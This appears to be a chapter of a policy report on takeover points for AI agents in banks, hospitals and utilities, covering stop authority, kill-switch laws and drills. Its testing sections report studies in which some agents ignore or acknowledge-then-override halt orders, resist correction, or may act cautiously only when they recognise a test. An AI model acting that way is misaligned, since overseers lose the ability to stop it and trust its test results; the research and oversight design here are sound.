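| When a device can no longer control treatment | It loses its sensor or stays at its maximum dose | The device changes to a preset rate, and a clinician takes over | Up to 90 minutes on one insulin pump, perhaps only minutes for an anesthetic | Preset rate, then manual control | Effects of the drug already in the body | Evidence for insulin, inference for other treatments |
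| Before a high-risk drug reaches the patient | The dose exceeds a fixed limit | The pump blocks it, and a nurse or pharmacist checks the order | Minutes, or less in an emergency | A clinician sets the dose by hand | Doses already given | Inference |
| Before an AI's prescription reaches the pharmacy | The AI is new or changed, or physicians disagree with it too often | A physician approves each prescription | Weeks for acne, or until the tablets run out for a renewal | A physician prescribes, or a pharmacist provides a short supply | Doses already taken | Inference: Utah uses staged review, but nobody has shown that it prevents harm |
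| Before a patient moves or an operation is postponed | The plan conflicts with the patient's latest condition | The nurse in charge rejects it | Minutes to hours | Staff assign beds by phone and whiteboard | Harm from delayed care | Inference |
| When the health record fails | Orders or results stop arriving | The shift manager pauses ordering agents and starts the downtime procedure | Minutes for emergency care, longer for routine tests | Printed labels, paper charts and orders by phone | Missed doses and delayed tests | Evidence for the fallback's weak points, inference for pausing agents |
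| When unaided performance declines | Doctors detect less without AI than they used to | The head of department adds practice or limits use of the AI | Weeks to months | A second doctor checks, or patients return sooner | Harm from growths that doctors missed | Evidence for the trigger: one disputed study. Inference for the response |

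## Who may stop the agents, and what does the law require?

A takeover point needs somebody with the authority to use it. In a hospital, a night nurse may be the first to see that a dose is wrong, the software supplier may be the only firm able to halt the model, and a regulator may be the only body entitled to order the supplier to halt it. Perez treats this split between knowledge, capacity and authority as the main legal problem in stopping AI agents. The invented bank has the same problem, because a clerk who notices that the sanctions list is too short can't pause the release agent, and the supervisor who can pause it has no control over the supplier's model.

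### How oil refineries divide the authority

In August 2012 a corroded pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Staff looked for the source while the unit kept running, and then the pipe ruptured and caught fire. About 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment.

California responded with a rule for refineries, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations and in force since October 2017. It lets every employee, including contractors' staff, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm, and recommend a full or partial shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. That operator may order the shutdown because of a safety hazard without asking a manager first. The employer must document each recommendation and each shutdown.

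US federal law gives less authority to the people on site. According to Perez, the law leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators and gives other workers only a right to refuse dangerous work. A federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to order it.

The *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) from California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board reports that the state's refineries now comply with the rule and that safety has improved significantly. The rule has many other parts, from hazard analysis to staffing, so the improvement doesn't show how much the authority to stop work contributed.

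A bank could easily copy this division of authority. Any employee could recommend a hold on payments, the shift supervisor could order it, and the system would log both. But the bank's supervisor controls only the bank's own programs, while a refinery operator can shut down the whole unit from its controls. The bank would therefore need a contract that requires the supplier to act on the supervisor's request, names a contact and sets a response time.

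People who raise an alarm also need to know that somebody has heard it. On London Underground trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but doesn't apply the brakes, because a train stopped in a tunnel is hard to evacuate. Perez recounts that at Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

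One case suggests that simply telling people they are allowed to act may help. After the fatal escalator accident in Massachusetts, the transit authority ran an inexpensive campaign about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez conducted the only large study of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez settled disagreements with rules fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

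In 972 of them (80%), nothing interrupted the harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 by withdrawing or suspending their own systems, government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system, which is what people usually picture as a "kill switch".

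Perez asked whether anything could have stopped the system in the cases where nothing did. In 340 of them, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but unavailable, either because nobody had the legal authority to require it or because nobody had built the technical means.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
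|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Those with physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Those involving agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The last two rows, which overlap, matter most for essential services. They suggest that a law granting authority to stop agents would achieve little unless it also required someone to build a way to stop them.

This evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Of the 30 agentic systems without a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots, six were software agents and one was another type of system. Six cases are too few to estimate what a bank's payment agents need. The two models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and when Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

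The legal share is large partly because Perez set a coding rule that counts deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The database behind the 80% figure probably misses many successful stops, because a stop that works before anyone is hurt rarely makes the news.

### Few laws require a stop

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies written specifically to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it. They come from the EU, California, Vietnam, China (two) and South Korea (two). Most of the seven concern stopping a service or withdrawing permission to use it. California's law, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content. The EU's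 AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the South Korean laws are the only three that provide for stopping a system while it is running.

The count leaves out industry-specific laws, some of which are stricter, such as the EU rule requiring a kill function for trading algorithms. A bank or hospital may therefore have duties that the survey doesn't cover.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that the people assigned to oversee it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer, such as a bank or hospital, must assign those people.

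The Act doesn't define a safe state. It also doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need, in what order the parts should stop, or who may restart the system. These gaps are serious for an agent network because its safety depends on which part stopped and what the other parts are still doing.

Article 26(5) separately requires deployers to suspend use if they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when they follow its instructions. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer gets no independent means of finding the risk. Public authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the deadline they set can be as long as 15 working days, whereas the invented bank had five minutes. The authorities may not use the stop button themselves.

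Responsibility can also move away from the firm that is able to act. If a hospital group puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the law treats the group as the provider. The original developer may still run the model, but its remaining duty is to cooperate with the new provider, mainly to help it show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage and safety components in the supply of electricity. They agreed on a later date, August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which include many medical devices. An agent that only schedules power plants might not count as a safety component. The high-risk list probably doesn't cover the bank's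 payment agents, since it includes credit scoring but not payments.

### South Korea, Vietnam and a bill in Congress

| Law | Who can have a running system stopped | Trigger | Must the means to stop exist in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing it, or the deployer | The deployer's own judgment of risk | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No, the ministry may only recommend it |
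| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, or a state agency | A serious incident | Not expressly |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident | Yes, for large developers |

South Korea has the clearest trigger for an emergency shutdown. A company that receives a request for one must comply unless it has good cause not to. But any central agency can make the request, no agency is designated to lead, and the company may never have built the means to comply. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't solve these problems. It lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

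Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, specifies more fully who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act on a risk of serious harm before any incident occurs. This trigger is better for essential services because the first incident may be irreversible.

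Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on July 23, 2026, with one cosponsor. The bill would require developers above set levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, block a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, such as throttling, suspending or shutting down the system. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

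The bill would also direct the Secretary to consider requiring a switch to a backup system, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Few of the other laws and proposals mention either. However, Perez notes that orders under the bill would have no time limit and no conditions for resuming operation. The bill went to a subcommittee and had not become law by early October. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

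### How Montana dropped its shutdown requirement

Montana came close to writing takeover points into law. As introduced, SB 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), covered critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by AI. It would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer would also have had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, have a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, and test and review that plan every year.

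The version that the Montana Legislature enacted contains none of this. In the bill's title, "a risk management policy" replaced "shutdown capabilities". After deploying the system, the deployer must write a reasonable policy that takes a recognized framework into account. The duty applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. According to Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The statute also cites ISO/IEC 4200, evidently an error for ISO/IEC 42001.

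"A reasonable amount of time" was vague, but a court or regulator could have interpreted it by comparing the time people need with the time the process allows. The enacted law has no such standard, so a utility can comply by producing a well-written document even if it has no way to run the plant without its agents.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) released joint advice on AI agents. The advice has no legal force. The full text is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its most cautious recommendation is that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems.

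The guidance asks for human control at three stages: monitoring and interruption while an agent works, approval before important decisions, and auditing and reversal afterward. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. By default, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, and the system should keep providing partial service when some functions fail. Organizations should be able to restore an earlier, well-behaved version of an agent.

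The agencies describe a case in which several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent makes a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies advise organizations to decide beforehand, in their policies, who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

Read literally, the low-risk rule would exclude all three of the invented bank's agents, and probably any agent that dispatches power or orders drugs. Yet the same document describes agents already operating across critical infrastructure, and much of its advice would be unnecessary if they handled only trivial work. A utility that uses agents for more than low-risk work still needs the other recommendations, but "stop and ask" is a poor default where stopping is itself dangerous. In those cases, the agent should hand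 over to a fallback while it waits for an answer.

### Should the law impose stop powers?

The argument for requiring stops by law is that the supplier pays to build a stop, while patients and bank customers suffer much of the harm if there isn't one. Voluntary cooperation also tends to fail when several firms must act together. Perez cites the effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because they would have quit.

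A government that lacks a suitable legal power may also use an unsuitable one. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. A hospital whose agents ran on one of those models would have had to start its downtime procedure because of a dispute it had no part in.

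The same episode supports the main objection to official stops, that they can do great harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the ban may not have been the only cause.

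Stopping a system can also be dangerous when the people who stop it have the authority to do so and follow their instructions. In July 2013 firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. They shut down the locomotive, as railway instructions directed, and nothing else was supplying the air brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. An official who orders a bank's or a hospital's agents to halt could know just as little about what depends on them to keep running.

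Another objection is that a law requiring a human overseer with a stop button may create what the researchers Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang named a *liability sponge*, a person who absorbs responsibility for a machine without really controlling it. Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform. If the bank's supervisor needs seven minutes to stop payments that start leaving after five, whoever approved that design is at fault. A fair law would hold the organization responsible unless it could show that its staff had enough time, information and authority. It would also protect anyone who stopped the agents in good faith and turned out to be wrong.

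These objections apply much more strongly to broad government orders than to a duty on firms to build and maintain the stop. The stop disrupts nothing until somebody uses it, and the duty addresses what seems to be missing for agents. An official order is too slow to be the first response and is most useful when a firm refuses to act or when the same fault affects many firms.

Perez would let an agency order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to halt specified agent activity, but only to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for resuming, and would expire unless renewed. The firms affected could seek a quick review. Perez would also require banks, hospitals and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is stopped, and finds no such duty in existing law. That duty should come first, because every power to stop agents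 is safer to use once a fallback exists.

### Who should permit a restart?

None of the laws in Perez's survey specifies who may return a stopped AI system to service, or on what evidence. Aviation has a working model for these decisions. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without waiting to establish the cause of the crashes. They lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. They likewise required a modified battery system when they grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires. Both orders required airlines to show that they had removed the danger, but neither set a date for the return to service or made it wait for the accident investigation to finish.

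For agents, larger stops should require more permission. The following division is a proposal that no study has tested.

| What stopped | Who may stop it | Who permits the restart |
|---|---|---|
| One task or payment | Any trained supervisor | The same supervisor, after checking it |
| One agent or line of work | The supervisor on shift | The shift manager, with an engineer who has confirmed the repair |
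| The whole network | The supervisor on shift | The senior manager responsible for the service and an independent risk officer |
| A model, by official order | The authority named in law | That authority for the model, then each organization for its own service |

One person should be able to stop the agents, but restarting a large system should take two, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart, provided the fallback works. The second person should not be responsible for how much work the agents complete. The supplier can provide evidence but shouldn't decide alone, and no agent should have a vote.

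The last row needs two permissions because an authority can establish that a supplier has corrected a model, but it can't know whether a particular bank has reconciled its unconfirmed payments, reloaded its balances and checked that its stop mechanism still works.

If nobody gives permission to restart the agents, the fallback should continue. British railways once used a similar rule. Guards placed small explosive charges on the track behind a stalled train, and a driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed with caution. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book told drivers to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. But a fallback can't run indefinitely, because staff tire and queues grow. The manager should set a time for the next decision on whether to restart, but never promise a time for the restart.

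## How can takeover points be tested before they are needed?

A stop button, a fallback program and a restart procedure go unused while the agents work normally, so a fault in any of them can stay hidden for months. The invented bank might change the release agent's credentials in March, forget to update the program that revokes them, and discover the mistake during an emergency in November. Testing can reveal such faults earlier, but a stop that works in a test may still fail when staff are tired, the problem is unfamiliar or the model is newer.

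### Four stages of testing

The bank should begin with tests that can't harm anyone and move toward its live service only as the results improve. CISA and its partners recommend a similar order for AI in industrial equipment, with operators testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production.

| Stage | What the bank does | What this can show | What it can't show |
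|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism check | Triggers each stop separately | Whether the stop works, and how fast | Whether anyone would use it in time |
| Injected faults | Breaks things deliberately in a simulated copy of the network | How a fault spreads, and what keeps running after a stop | How people react, or the effect of faults nobody thought to inject |
| Unannounced faults | Gives staff a normal shift in a simulator, with a fault at a time they don't know | Whether different crews notice, decide and act in time | How they would behave with real money at stake |
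| Limited live drill | Stops a small part of the real service | Whether permissions, contacts and the fallback work in practice | What would happen in a larger failure |

Staff test the release agent's stop by revoking its credential and running the same checks that would confirm a real halt. They also confirm that the fallback has started with current balances. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a program that reads every tool result and ends the agent's work when a stop signal appears. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models before the agent took any further action, and it never triggered in 60 runs without a signal. Success was almost guaranteed because the program doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it would not stop an agent running outside its control.

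The next stage uses *fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing faults to see what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous for testers to wait for. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, calls to the model and calls to other software. The tool records runs with and without the fault in matching logs, but people still have to compare them by hand. *MA-Mesh* (2026) kills selected agents partway through a task, disturbs their prompts and combines several kinds of failure.

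The bank could load a shortened sanctions list, drop a payment confirmation, or kill the release agent after it sends a payment but before it records it. The bank should then trigger the stop while each fault is spreading. Such tests can be cheap. In *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025), AI agents planned and ran a full cycle of fault tests on cloud software in 11 to 25 minutes, for less than a dollar.

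When staff join the tests, the timing has to be secret. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment in which 18 pilots faced a stall, wind shear and an engine failure in a simulator. They responded more slowly and followed procedures less well when the event surprised them. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* links stronger startle to slower information processing. A drill that everyone expects at 10:00 will therefore make the bank's staff look better prepared than they are. Most sessions should contain no fault, and some should contain a harmless oddity, because otherwise a crew that stops everything at the first surprise would get a perfect score.

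A live drill can start with payments between the bank's own accounts. It could then include 1% of customer payments, so a ten-minute pause would delay only about two of them.

### What to measure

Suppose a shortened sanctions list loads in the simulator at 10:00. The supervisor notices at 10:05 and presses stop at 10:07. The screening agent stops that same minute, after clearing 140 payments with the faulty list. The release agent has sent 60 of those payments by the time the last one leaves at 10:08.

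| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the fault until a person recognizes a problem | 5 minutes |
| Time to halt | From detection until the agents' last action takes effect | 3 minutes |
| Actions completed after the stop | Actions that take effect after the stop command | 20 payments |
| Share of effects undone | Affected actions that staff cancel or reverse | 104 of 140 (74%): 80 in the queue and 24 returned by other banks |
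| Operator success rate | Share of drills in which staff finish within the time available | This drill fails, since the first affected payment left after 5 minutes |
| Service lost during fallback | Normal work that the fallback doesn't complete | 300 of 1,000 payments (30%) |
| Time to safe resumption | From the halt until the agents can work again with checked data | 50 minutes |

The bank should report these measures together, because improving one can worsen another. Cutting off every payment system at once might reduce the 20 late payments to zero, but it would also stop the wages. The bank should also count false stops and report its slowest crews' times as well as the average. For the effects that staff could not undo, it should report the value as well as the percentage, because the 36 remaining payments might be worth £1,000 each, or one of them might be worth £5 million.

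### Testing whether agents stop when asked

Counting the actions an agent takes after being told to stop also shows how far it cooperates. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, agents checking a server's health received a notice to halt after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task.

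These models never mentioned the notice when it appeared at the end of a command's output. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was in a command's output. Newer models obey direct orders far more often, but the experiment shows why testers should count a model's actions instead of accepting its acknowledgment.

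*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes 67 interruption scenarios in a larger set of safety tests, covering work such as dispensing medication, moving goods in a warehouse and running laboratory equipment. In each scenario, the agent receives an order to stop, pause or wait for review just before a pending step. A second AI then plays a user who presses the agent to continue, perhaps because the work is nearly finished. The simulated user is not allowed to pretend that anyone has withdrawn the order.

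An agent fails if, after the order, it does any of the following:

- continues the work or carries out a queued change
- publishes results or reports the work as complete to other systems
- resumes without clearance
- acknowledges the order but carries on

It may still inspect the work, pause or cancel it, save its state, report what has happened and ask for permission to resume.

Each of 12 models faced every scenario twice, once with instructions that emphasized trust and once with a warning about safety. Agents failed 12.3% of interruption tests on average, according to one AI judge (Llama 4 Maverick). Llama 3.3 70B accounted for most of the failures. It failed 91% of the time, while the other 11 models averaged about 5%. GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never failed.

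The choice of judge may have affected these figures. Llama 4 Maverick also flagged agents for resisting or delaying a correction in 84.7% of the tests for that fault, but Jia and colleagues list it among the less common problems when GPT-5.4 is the judge. When people checked a sample covering all the types of risk, two reviewers of the same run agreed 80% of the time, and an individual reviewer's verdict matched GPT-5.4's 78% of the time. A bank can avoid much of this uncertainty by counting the payments that went out after the stop.

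The results also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o-mini failed only 7.5% of the interruption tests in ForesightSafety-SAGE but never stopped in Munirathinam's server task. One likely reason is that agents in ForesightSafety-SAGE had tools for checking control signals and pausing work, whereas the server agent had only one tool, for running commands. A bank therefore has to test agents with its own tools and its own stop messages.

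Tests should also continue for some time after the stop. Most ForesightSafety-SAGE tests ended within four exchanges. When Jia and colleagues allowed ten exchanges in 180 scenarios covering all types of risk, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43% to 49%. In all four interruption failures they traced in detail, the agent behaved safely for the first two exchanges.

An agent should sometimes halt without being told to, because something it needs is missing or wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests this with 97 analytical tasks. GPT-6 Astra stopped in only 23% of the cases where it should have. When the instructions added that a justified stop counted as completing the task, this rose to 79%, but the share of cases where it correctly carried on fell from 82% to 67%. With the same instruction, the other 12 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time. A test that contained only reasons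 to stop would have missed the drop in Astra's ability to carry on when it should.

### How often to test a stop

Plant engineers call a periodic test that reveals hidden faults in a rarely used safety function a *proof test*. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, show how the interval between tests affects reliability. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and each test finds every fault so that staff can repair it. The chance that the stop is broken at time *t* after a test is

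1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup> ≈ λ*t*

This chance grows in a nearly straight line, from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one, where *T* is the interval between tests. An emergency could come at any point in the interval, so the average chance that the stop fails when someone needs it is half the maximum:

average chance of failure = λ × *T* / 2

If a stop develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, yearly tests leave a 9.4% chance that it will fail when needed. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.8%.

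Real tests don't find every fault. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives several reasons. Testing some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, would destroy them. Staff can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without endangering workers. Similarly, a bank can't ask its supplier to shut down a model that other customers depend on just to test the shutdown.

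If a frequent test finds a share *c* of the faults, and a rarer but complete test finds the rest, the formula becomes

average chance of failure = *c* × λ × *T*₁ / 2 + (1 − *c*) × λ × *T*₂ / 2

*T*₁ is the interval between the frequent tests and *T*₂ the interval between complete ones. Suppose the bank's monthly check finds 80% of hidden faults. With a complete test every year, the average chance of failure is 2.7%. With one every five years, it is almost 11%, which is worse than doing a complete test every year and no monthly checks. Testing the stop button every month can therefore give false confidence if nobody checks the fallback behind it.

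The fault rate has to come from the bank's own records. If 15 stops develop three faults in a year, the rate is 0.2 per stop per year, but three faults are too few for a reliable estimate. Green and Bell recommend a more careful statistical method when there are fewer than ten faults. They also advise testers to record the condition they found the equipment in, whether it would have worked in an emergency, and whether it has become slower. If an engineer renews an expired credential just before the test, the test will miss that fault.

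Software faults also do not occur at the constant rate the formula assumes, because changes introduce many of them. The bank should therefore test each stop after every relevant change as well as on schedule.

### What 60 clean drills prove

A proof test covers the equipment, but a takeover also depends on people. If the chance of failure in each drill is *p*, the chance of *n* successful drills in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule for drug trials, where it gives an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that no patient had.

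After 60 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 5%. *R-BED* (2026) gives the number of trials without a failure needed for other limits: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A control room could realistically run 29 drills, which is enough to support the common assumption in process plants that an operator fails to respond to an alarm one time in ten. No bank will run 2,995 drills with its staff, so drills alone can't show that bank staff fail less than once in a thousand times.

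The rule assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. Suppose five crews each repeat one scenario 12 times. If a crew that succeeds once will always succeed, the 60 drills provide only five independent results, and the upper limit is 45%. Tests of agents have the same problem, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no failures in 134 interruption tests, which suggests a limit of 2.2%. But these were 67 scenarios run twice, so 4.5% is a safer limit, and it applies only to situations like those tested.

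Harder drills can provide more evidence than additional easy ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the value of a clean result depends on how differently good and bad systems perform in the test. Suppose a bad takeover point would fail a difficult drill 90% of the time and a good one only 10%. A single success then makes the odds that the takeover point is bad nine times lower. If a bad one would fail an easier drill once in 1,000 times and a good one once in 2,000, the bank would need about 4,400 successes to learn as much. The 90% and 10% are assumptions here, and the true rates are hard to know. The bank could estimate how often a bad takeover point fails by deliberately disabling part of the takeover point in a simulator and seeing how often the drill reveals it.

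### What existing drills have found

Software companies have the most experience of deliberately breaking their own live services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice, called *chaos engineering*, to Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program shuts down working servers at random. Netflix reported a success in 2014, when Amazon had to restart many of the machines it rented out. Of more than 2,700 Netflix database servers, 218 restarted and 22 of those did not come back. Software replaced those 22 automatically, and customers lost no service. This is good evidence for practicing automatic recovery, but people had little to do.

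Before its six-hour outage in October 2021, Facebook had long rehearsed losing data centers and whole regions, but never the network connecting them all. When that network failed, engineers also lost many of the tools they would have used to repair it, and some had to go to the data centers in person. Facebook credited its earlier drills with helping it restore services without a dangerous surge in demand, but the drills had not prepared staff to work without those tools.

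Grid operators rehearse restoration mainly in simulators, because they can't black out a region for practice. North American rules require regional coordinators to hold two restoration exercises a year. Grid operators must also ensure that every *black-start* generator, which can start without outside electricity, is tested at least once every three years. These tests can miss the conditions of a real emergency. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than half of the state's primary black-start generators had problems at some point, the Wall Street Journal reported. The grid narrowly avoided a complete blackout, so operators did not have to attempt a restart with the remaining generators.

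The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks to test their systems regularly since January 2025. Most financial firms must test the systems behind their important functions every year, and their plans must include switching to backup equipment. Supervisors also select some firms for a tougher test at least every three years, in which hired attackers try to break into live systems without the firm's defenders knowing in advance. A bank could add a compromised payment agent to such a test. The results are normally confidential, so the public has little evidence of how well banks detect and stop the attacks.

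Hospitals have published more. A German university hospital rehearsed 72 hours without computers, involving its pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and data center. Staff first spent eight months examining every process that relied on computers and writing paper procedures where necessary. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* reports that participants gave the exercise an 85% rating for usefulness, but their rating doesn't show whether patients would have been safe. The preparation may have been as useful as the exercise, because it forced each department to write down what it would do.

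The best evidence that practice helps comes from four Swiss hospital pharmacies, which each rehearsed two disasters with about fifty casualties. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* found that staff completed 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second time, at least four months later. The time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The study had no comparison group, and staff knew more about what the assessors wanted by the second exercise. But after the first exercise, three pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing one, which is a plausible reason for the better results.

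Simulations can leave out the hardest part of a failure. The exercise in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* sent seven simulated patients through a virtual hospital whose records and ordering system had failed. It assumed that the network and internal messaging, which the emergency ordering program relied on, still worked. A hospital would need a separate drill for a failure that also took down the network.

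Live drills can show which steps take the most time. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned night shutdown in which an average order took nearly 19 minutes. About eight of those minutes passed before a nurse confirmed the order, and another seven before the receiving department verified it. Louder notifications might therefore have helped more than a faster ordering program. Staff knew about the shutdown in advance, so an unexpected one would probably have gone worse.

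### Tests that agents recognize and updates overtake

Kaur points out that if a model adopts the same cautious strategy whenever it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind add little evidence. Even a thousand clean results would mostly show that the model recognizes tests.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests of cooperation much more than tests of an enforced stop, which works either way. To test cooperation, the bank could briefly pause its live agents at random times and record what they do. Because these drills would really stop the agents, the agents could not tell them from any other stop. Each pause must be short enough not to harm customers.

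An update can also make a good test result out of date. Jia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of particular versions. DeepSeek V3.2 failed 9.7% of the interruption tests and the newer V4 Pro failed 1.5%, as scored by the same AI judge, but the next version could be worse. Changing an agent's instructions can have a similar effect, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

If a supplier updates its model every month, the bank can repeat 299 simulated stops each time, or about ten a day, but it can't repeat 60 staff drills. It should repeat the mechanism checks and fault injection after a new model or tool is introduced, and the operator drills after a new screen, procedure or staffing level is. If an update makes faults spread faster or look different, the bank should repeat both the technical tests and the drills. It should keep the old version in service until the new one passes, so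 it needs a supplier that gives notice of updates and doesn't withdraw the old version immediately.

### When a drill does the damage

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. Staff had switched off some of the reactor's protection. Facebook's 2021 outage began during routine work, when a command meant to measure the network's capacity disconnected the network. A fault in another program had let the command through.

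A drill should therefore leave independent protection switched on and run only when the fallback is already working. The bank should set a limit in advance, such as 50 delayed payments, and have a program end the drill automatically if that limit is reached. The drill should not coincide with paydays or maintenance. In DORA's attack tests, a small team inside the firm knows about the test and can halt it, and the same arrangement would suit an unannounced drill.

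People may also mistake a real emergency for a drill. On September 11, 2001, US air defense staff asked whether the first report of a hijacking was part of an exercise. Staff should treat every alarm as real until the drill's organizers tell them otherwise, and the organizers need an agreed phrase to announce a real fault.

A hospital can test an anesthetic device on a simulated patient, because stopping a real patient's anesthetic to see whether the staff react would be too dangerous. It can limit live drills to work that can safely wait, such as routine bed assignments. Evidence about the most dangerous failures will always come from simulators.

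### Should operators have to prove they can manage without AI?

Some advocates of AI safety want organizations to prove that people can take over, as a condition of letting AI run an important system. In one version, the organization would have to show that it can operate for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors below an agreed limit. It would also measure how long staff need to regain stable manual control and how many of them have practiced. When the AI was brought back, it would at first only advise the people running the system.

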